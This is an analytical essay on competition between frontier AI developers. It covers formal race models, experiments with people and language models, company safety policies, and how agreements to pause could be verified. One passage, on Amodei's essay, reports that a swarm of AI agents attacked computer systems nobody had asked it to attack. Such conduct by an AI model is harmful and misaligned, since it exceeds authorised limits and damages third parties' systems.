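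In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, but more dangerous when there are many. The effect on safety reverses at the number of firms where the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative. A plausible explanation is impatience. Firms that expect to benefit from AGI want it soon, but speed matters less to them once AGI is close, so they put the extra resources into safety. Firms that expect to be harmed by AGI have a reason to delay it, which restrains them a little. That reason weakens when AGI is close no matter what any one firm does, so they put the extra resources into beating the others. Limiting compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms.

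Gan also finds that more developers mean more risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two developers devote 11% of their compute to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote all of it except the 5% reserved for safety. The table compares the resulting risks with those in Polborn's model when v = 0.1 and k = 3. The two models make different assumptions, so only the direction of change is comparable.

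| Developers | Risk in Polborn's model | Risk in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 81% |

The 4.7% figure allows for a player loosening its restrictions a lot at once. Polborn's formula covers only small changes and gives 4.5%. For ten players the difference is larger, 3.4% instead of the formula's 2.6%, so extra rivals help less than the formula suggests.

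### Where the models part ways

Much of the disagreement is about the size of the prize. Let v be the prize divided by what a developer would lose in a catastrophe if it had not won. In Polborn's model, and in a version of Gan's where each developer's own danger stays the same as others join, the private gain from going slightly faster is proportional to

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

This is largest with two developers when v is below 1, with three at v = 3, and with four at v = 10. Gan assumes v = 3, meaning a prize three times as large as each developer's existing business. The incentive is therefore the same in both models, which differ mainly in their assumptions about how much the players have to lose.

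Polborn considers it mild to assume that v is at most 1, because at v = 1 a player would give up a safe life without the prize for an even chance of the prize or a catastrophe. The assumption seems right for people who expect a catastrophe to kill them. But a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company, and if they think of a catastrophe as a bankruptcy, v could easily be 3 or 10. At those values, a third or fourth competitor would make the race worse.

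The models also combine the developers' dangers differently. In Polborn's model, five equally loose developers are no more dangerous than two, because either all of them are below a single unknown limit or none is. In the version of Gan's model with fixed danger per developer, each new developer adds its own chance of disaster. Beyond three developers, each has slightly less reason to race, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers. Polborn's assumption suits a flaw that all current methods share. Choi and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly rely on the same few methods and underlying models, which makes such a flaw more likely. Gan's assumption suits accidents that depend on how each company runs its own systems. Real developers probably face both kinds of danger, so a new developer would add some risk, but less than if its failures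 were independent of everyone else's.

Finally, Polborn's players can add safety without using any resources, whereas the firms of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues must divert resources from speed. Splitting up a company can therefore leave its safety work short of resources in their model but not in Polborn's. Frontier developers have to divide scarce chips and researchers between safety and speed, which favours the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on this point. A new competitor that brings its own chips is a different case, closer to Gan's.

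### Mergers and a cautious public developer

The models disagree most about mergers that leave several competitors. If three developers become two, the risk in Gan's model falls from 75% to 53%, provided the merged company has only as much compute as one of the original three. Gan's figures don't cover a merged company that keeps the compute of both, which would be faster. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, pooling resources helps because a larger share goes to safety. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can work on both safety and new capabilities. In Polborn's model with a small prize, however, going from three developers to two makes matters worse.

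Merging all the developers into one would end the rivalry in any of these models, but only if no competitor remained outside. *Should there be just one western AGI project* discusses whether China would speed up in response to an American merger, and whether the combined compute would make the single project faster. If China did speed up, the merger would leave two hostile rivals racing, which is the most dangerous number in Polborn's model when v is at most 1. A merger would also end any competition to be the safest and concentrate power over AI in one organisation. Katzke and Futerman count that concentration among the main dangers of winning the race, but none of the models of market structure includes it.

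Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in some circumstances, society is better off when a public developer that puts safety before speed enters the race. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project could offer a safer path to AGI and also make private companies more careful. The reasoning is that rivals are under less pressure and slow down too, as they do when a company credibly commits to going slowly.

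Gan's model suggests that this response may be weak. If one of three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, as the common rule requires, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three. When one of N developers slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each developer's own business. This is always true with two developers, but with four the prize must be more than eight times as large, and if it is smaller, the others speed up.

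In Polborn's model, the least cautious competitor determines the risk, so a cautious public developer does not reduce it directly. It can help only by taking enough of the prize that the others have less to gain from recklessness, which requires an AI good enough to compete. It would also need a budget and a mandate that let it stay cautious while losing, when politicians would be most tempted to tell it to hurry.

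## Evidence that rivalry changes safety choices

Formal models show how rivalry could reduce safety work, but not how much it does in practice. The available evidence comes from people and language models playing simplified races, and from what developers have written and done about their own precautions.

### A race in which developers copy success

The experiments use a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) introduced in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B. Safe development costs a little and takes one round per step. Unsafe development costs nothing and is s times as fast, but with probability p the developer suffers a setback and loses everything. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who finish together share it.

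Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory. They simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more, rather than assuming that developers work out their best strategy.

Suppose the prize is much larger than anything developers earn on the way. Two safe developers get half of it each after W rounds, or B/(2W) a round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each averages (1 − p)sB/(2W) a round. Both do better by being safe if

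p > 1 − 1/s

Safe development may still fail to spread, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If both kinds are equally common, unsafe developers win a full prize as often as they share one, while safe developers only ever share one. Safe development then earns more only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, but unsafe development takes over. Below 33%, they do better if they all take the risk. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps them safe without any rule. With more than two racers, the upper threshold rises because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

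If the prize is very distant, income along the way matters more than winning, and safe developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues also find cases where developers are too careful and regulators should encourage risk. But they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

Copying only loosely describes a market with five leading companies, and who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers that each race only against their neighbours in a network. Unsafe development became much rarer when a few developers had many competitors and most had few, but it hardly changed when all had the same number. The leading AI companies nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the second case.

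### People playing the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the model's creators, had people play a version of this game online. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The main analysis covers 338 participants, each playing a company racing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose a safe move, worth one step, or an unsafe move, worth 1.5, and then saw the other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid both players 1 unit if both moves were safe and 2 units if both were unsafe. If the players chose differently, the unsafe one got 2.4 units and the safe one 0.6.

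Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who played unsafe half the time under the 60% cap therefore had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

The three caps fall on either side of the model's two thresholds, so people should have played much more safely at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han registered this prediction in advance, but participants chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in both groups. A second registered prediction, that people who took more risk in a gambling task would play less safely, also failed.

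Participants under the 10% cap played unsafe 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the early results, and recruited a different mix of people for it. About 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

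The cap may have mattered so little partly because a player could win the whole prize by taking a small risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. Under the 90% cap, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and is worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. Each player therefore has a reason to be slightly less safe than the other. A setback hurts only the player who caused it, so the only harm players do to each other is positional, as in the 2013 model when enmity is 1.

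### What the players responded to

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had. For a player whose own last move was safe, a 50% chance of playing unsafe rises to about 65% if the rival's last move was unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

This is what the mechanism predicts, but the rival's move may not be the cause. Both players in a pair share a history, and some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for such differences between pairs, and its coefficient is only 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057.

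The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead made an unsafe move less likely (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but only when both players had just played safe. For a player whose own last move was unsafe, the same analysis implies that a lead goes with slightly more unsafe play. Leaving out the first-round choice shrinks the coefficient to −0.238 and raises the p-value to 0.113. Because the result depends so much on the choice of analysis, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

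Even a solid result could be explained by the rules of the game. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who expected to lose could play unsafe without fearing one and earn 1.4 units more each round. A company that is behind in AI can still suffer a setback if its own system fails.

The largest gap in the design is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to what a competitor does but not whether they would have acted more safely without one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. Those studies are better evidence that competition itself encourages risk, though few involve repeated races in which danger builds up.

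The game's £2 prize is also far smaller than the stakes in a company's decision about a dangerous model. Larger stakes raise both the reward for winning and the loss from a disaster, so it isn't clear whether real developers would be more or less careful than the players. No one outside the game could be hurt, either. People might be more careful if a setback also harmed others, or less careful if others bore most of the loss.

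### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the people in this experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han are among its co-authors, so the two studies are not independent. Each model played 60 games' worth of moves against copies of itself.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
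| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

All the players faced the same incentives, so incentives alone cannot explain the results. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each player's next move. For people and for Claude Sonnet 5, about half of the model's predictive weight came from the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered most, and for two of the Gemini models it was the cap on risk. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, a pattern that people did not show.

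In a separate test, Pham and colleagues made small changes to the instructions, describing each company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had much less effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

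It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence about human developers. They would matter more if companies let such models make decisions about speed and safety, because the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then affect those decisions more than competition does.

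### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers have stated in writing that their precautions depend on what others do. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

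Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. The revision is thus evidence that the company expected rivalry to make its promise hard to keep, not that a particular rival had already forced the change.

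Anthropic's policy now contains three commitments tied to competitors. The first two apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
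| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises apply when a developer has a comfortable lead or when its rivals are all careful. They don't cover the main concern in the race models, a close competitor with weak protections. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The second commitment is what a player in a stag hunt would offer, since Anthropic promises restraint if others can show theirs. However, it requires strong evidence about all competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

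OpenAI's condition works in the other direction, by allowing weaker safeguards when a rival is careless. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could cause severe harm, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, it announced an exception, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

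OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These are real limits, but the third may be easier to meet than it looks, because a second dangerous system may seem to add little risk when one is already on the market. The same reasoning underlies Polborn's model, in which only the least cautious developer affects the risk. The reasoning fails if each company's system can cause its own disaster, as in Gan's model.

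The promise of a public announcement is useful to outsiders because an announced adjustment would be much stronger evidence of a race than the clause itself, which shows only what a company wants to be free to do. A company might also use the clause to blame competitors when it drops an expensive safeguard for its own reasons.

### Shortened tests and a delayed release

There is less evidence that developers have actually cut safety work. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If the reports are right, reviews became shorter as competition grew. But OpenAI was also automating part of its testing, and an automated test can check the same things in less time. A review's length is a poor measure of its quality unless we also know which tests the company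 ran and what it did with the results.

Anthropic has made two changes that look like safety cuts, though its explanations for them don't mention competitors. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state. It said the dangers covered by the standard came mostly from many people misusing a model or from the model itself misbehaving, not from an insider stealing it. These explanations could be sincere, but the changes also made it easier to move quickly.

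The clearest recent case is a counterexample to the claim that rivalry always outweighs caution. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop better safeguards, including against hacking, although no competitor had agreed to wait too. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

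The delay is compatible with the race models, in which a company may hold back if it is confident of its position or thinks the danger is high enough. Delaying a release also sets a company back less than delaying development, since it can keep using the unreleased model for its own research. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a late release lengthens the lag before rivals see what the company has built, but need not slow the company's progress at all.

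*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to weaken the company's position much. They may also have taken the announcement as a sign that the new model was unusually powerful, so the rise is weak evidence of how the market values caution. Nolan adds that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, which gave it another reason to be seen to wait. If a delay can benefit a company by improving its reputation, safety is itself partly positional, and the pressure to cut it is weaker than Askell and colleagues assumed.

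### Telling rivalry from other motives

A company with no competitors might also shorten its tests to bring in revenue sooner, especially if it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. This motive is hard to separate from rivalry, because companies probably make some of those promises in order to keep up with one another.

Even a developer with no rivals could sensibly drop a safety test if it learned that the risk was smaller than it had thought, or found a quicker test that worked as well. Similarly, a developer might test for longer because its latest model alarmed the people who built it, rather than because competition had eased.

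These explanations imply different timing for cuts to testing. If rivalry is the cause, a developer should test similar models for less time when a competitor has just launched or is about to, and for longer when the competitor runs into trouble. If the cause is the need for revenue, testing should shrink when money is short, even for products with no close competitor. If the cause is a new estimate of the risk, the developer should be able to show evidence from before the decision, and should cut only the tests that the evidence made unnecessary.

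Checking this would require knowing when each model was ready for testing, which tests its developer planned and ran, and when it was released. Companies often launch models close together for reasons unrelated to rivalry, such as the arrival of new chips, so unexpected events are the most informative. Anthropic's delay may be one. If its competitors used the six weeks to test more, that would suggest that pressure from Anthropic had been limiting their testing. If they brought their own launches forward, they would be treating its caution as a chance to get ahead. A single episode could not settle the question, because competitors might also have changed their plans after the announcement alerted them to a danger in their own models.

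An experiment could isolate the effect of rivalry more cleanly by having one group of players compete for the whole prize while another splits it equally regardless of the outcome, with the risks and other payoffs unchanged. Any difference in unsafe play would then come from the competition. To test whether people copy a rival's recklessness, the experiment could have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, so that a shared history could not explain why the players' moves match. The game of Fernández Domingos and Han leaves out the hazard externality, which an experiment could add by making the loser suffer from the winner's setback.

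## Agreements between developers to slow down

Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, but it will often lack the evidence it needs to do so. An agreement between developers could supply that evidence and let each developer slow down without falling behind the others. To do this, the agreement has to bind every close rival, limit the speed of development itself, and expose cheating before the cheater gains a useful lead.

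A rival outside the agreement can speed up openly. A signatory can also speed up if the agreement covers only matters other than speed, such as audits, or if nobody would notice.

### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three developers face a 75% risk of catastrophe when each spends half its compute on capability research. The table shows what happens when one developer cuts its share and the other two respond in the way that is best for them.

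| Restrained developer's share | Each rival's share | Risk | Risk if all three make the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row gives the pace the three developers would choose under a common rule. A developer that adopts this pace alone removes nearly all the danger from its own research, which is a third of the total. Its rivals slow down somewhat because they now compete mainly with each other, but their slowdown accounts for only about a fifth of the fall in cumulative hazard. The developer that adopted the slower pace finishes about four years after them, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

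If all three developers promised to keep this pace, each would speed up again even if it trusted the others to keep their word. At this pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25% in Gan's units, and a developer deciding for itself would delay only if the month were worth at least 8.3%.

Developers cannot respond to one another in Gan's model, but firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's, and they sometimes hold back without a contract. Much of an agreement's value could therefore come from inspections that let developers see and respond to what others are doing.

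*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the research organisation GovAI, describes four ways to organise a pause after tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, or hire a single auditor and all pause if any developer's model failed its tests. The law could also require tests and pauses. Voluntary pausing leaves a cautious developer in the position shown in the table. The shared auditor is more promising, since it gives rivals the same information at the same time. However, Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid competitors to coordinate a pause.

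### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version has 1,171 signatories, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole do not exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

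The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees' open letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect recent government action. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model after officials examined its abilities.

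John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Common knowledge would help if developers are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do so too. The letter is good evidence that many researchers at rival companies share this worry, but weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because the signatories cannot commit their employers.

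### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

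Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the need to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

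The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
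3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would make a later agreement easier to verify, but only the second step would slow developers down, and Anthropic did not offer to take that step alone. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

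The blogger Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that two rival chief executives agreed with Dario Amodei within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." President Trump rejected the idea, saying it would give China an advantage.

Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence of willingness to slow down than either man's general support for the idea. Even a developer that intends to race has a reason to speak in favour of slowing down, because it gains if its rivals do so. But it has more to lose than an honest developer from letting in an evaluator who could expose a secret advance.

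### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons
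- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and mentions laws only as a possibility. Amodei described it as "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

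The accord includes all five leading American developers, which is an achievement, but no Chinese ones. It does not limit how fast companies develop AI. The auditors could catch a company that broke its promises, but the companies need not publish the results, so competitors may not find out. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution), objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends.

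*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers how much an agreement between developers could achieve if it made every developer do more safety research but didn't limit their speed.

| Compute for safety research | Compute for capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

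Developers respond to extra safety work by racing faster, which only partly explains why the risk stays so high. If they kept capability research at 50% of compute, Gan's formulas imply that a 25% safety share would lower the risk by 29 percentage points, to about 46%. Racing faster cancels about 8 points of that reduction. The risk stays high mainly because the race lasts only about 16 months, which is too short for researchers to learn what they need to, even with a much bigger safety effort.

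Better auditing might instead make the same safety research more productive. If each month of research produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% with developers' speed unchanged and to 66% once they had sped up. Auditors might also prevent harm in ways that Gan's model does not represent, for example by persuading a company not to release a dangerous AI system.

### Catching a secret advance in time

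Suppose the two developers who competed for a prize of 100 agree to be careful and one secretly speeds up. If the other finds out in time, it speeds up too, and both expect 40. The cheat therefore gets 72 if it escapes detection and 40 if it doesn't, compared with 50 for keeping its word. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection is at least

(72 − 50) / (72 − 40) = 69%

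In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies this reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause, a leader and a follower six months behind. The value to each country is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time. A 32% chance of detection (0.7/2.2) is then enough to deter cheating, because the gain from cheating is smaller relative to the possible loss.

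"In time" means before the follower catches up with the paused leader, which takes it 12 months at full speed. Gan calls this the response window, w. If inspectors make on average m discoveries a month while someone is cheating, their chance of making at least one within the window is

1 − e^(−mw)

With a 12-month window, inspectors need to find a continuing violation in an average of 31 months. This gives them a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12 months, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

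This kind of deterrence gives little protection against a country that cheats anyway, because 68% of secret advances would succeed. Lowering that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost each country more than it gains from the whole agreement.

To deter cheating, detection also has to lead to a response. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it stays paused, so its threat to resume is believable. The threat becomes less believable the more dangerous a race would be, since the honest country may prefer to let the other win. Gan finds that at the high levels of risk in the racing model, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating during the first six months of a pause. After that, safety research would have made a race survivable enough for the threat to deter cheating.

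### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Companies and governments can still install new chips during a pause in research. A country that starts cheating in the second year therefore has more compute than one that starts in the first, and it closes the same gap with its rival faster. This leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

Inspectors then have to find violations more quickly, which costs more. The table shows Gan's example, in which compute doubles every six months.

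| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when the window falls below 6.9 months. The agreement could last at least 32 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but the countries would never sign if monitoring were twice as expensive. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit falls from 19 months to 11, so a long argument about whether a violation had occurred could itself undermine the agreement.

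These dates come from values that Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from the racing model and the same monitoring cost, an agreement would work only between months 6 and 10. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that pauses for the full three years while the follower cheats still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. The window matters most if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm to its rival.

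The problem does not depend on the exact dates, and it affects existing proposals. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would happen only in audited facilities. Five years is much longer than any limit in Gan's example, so such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring, standards that tighten over time, or a limit on new chips, which would slow the process at its source.

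The countries can also make the agreement more valuable to keep by requiring both to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. This lowers the risk at the end of the pause, so each has more to lose by cheating. In the example, this extends the limit from 19 months to about 25.

Past treaties have included terms for withdrawal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an arms-control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted 15 years and could be extended for five more. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In an AI agreement, a notice period would help the other side only if the country leaving kept to the pause until the period ended, which inspectors would have to confirm.

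### What this means for companies

The two countries in Gan's example are further apart than the leading companies are. The follower has much less compute than the leader and depends heavily on what it learns from the leader. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement between that follower and the leader could not begin at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

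If two rivals start level, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement cannot work at the baseline cost. If the lead must be worth a year of full-speed progress, the agreement can last about 12 months. Agreements between companies therefore depend on whether early leads last, and OpenAI's early lead did not.

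Agreements between companies also have advantages over agreements between countries. An evaluator embedded in a company may notice a hidden training run sooner and more cheaply than an inspector who counts a foreign country's chips. A government can fine a company that cheats, whereas in Gan's game the only punishment is that the other side starts racing again. Embedded evaluators are therefore a sensible first step, provided they are allowed to report violations to someone who can act quickly.

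### Slowing down without China

*America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and that the supposed need for a global agreement comes from the fear that China would overtake the United States. If Chinese companies advance largely by learning from American ones, a slowdown by American developers alone would slow them too, because they would run out of things to copy.

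In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan puts this argument into a formula. Suppose a follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader, and also does research of its own. Let u be the ratio of the first kind of progress to the second at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, it catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ

months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close a six-month gap in six months. If four fifths of its progress came from the leader, it would need about 12 months, because that source dries up as the gap closes.

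Gan's four-fifths figure follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates of China's lag and catch-up time, not from measurement. As the assumed lag rises from four months to eight, the implied share that comes from the leader falls from 94% to 58%.

The table compares some options for the leading country while the follower races, and also includes a pause by both countries. The last two columns differ in what happens when one country finishes. In the first of these, the winner can end the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI for defence. In the second, the other country continues and can still cause a catastrophe.

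| Policy | Worldwide risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Worldwide risk if the other country continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety research | 41% | 86% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first finisher ends the danger, a year's pause by the leader alone is nearly as good as a year's pause by both, which gives a risk of 27%. This works because the leader moves its capability compute into safety research for the year. The follower has caught up by the end of the pause, but the leader then pulls ahead again because, in Gan's calibration, its own research is more than seven times as fast.

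A pause much longer than a year requires either China's participation or better security. If American companies halved the rate at which their findings reach the follower, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the risk would fall to 18%. If the follower's own research speed were cut by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its access to chips, the leader could pause for 13.5 months, and the risk would be 24%.

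The case against slowing alone is strongest if the first developer to finish cannot end the danger. The leader's pause then lowers the worldwide risk only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period with less safety research. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety advances, the risk after the pause would be 47%, so keeping safety research secret would be a mistake in that situation. Gan's results therefore favour sharing safety findings while guarding capability findings, although some discoveries may be hard to classify as one or the other.

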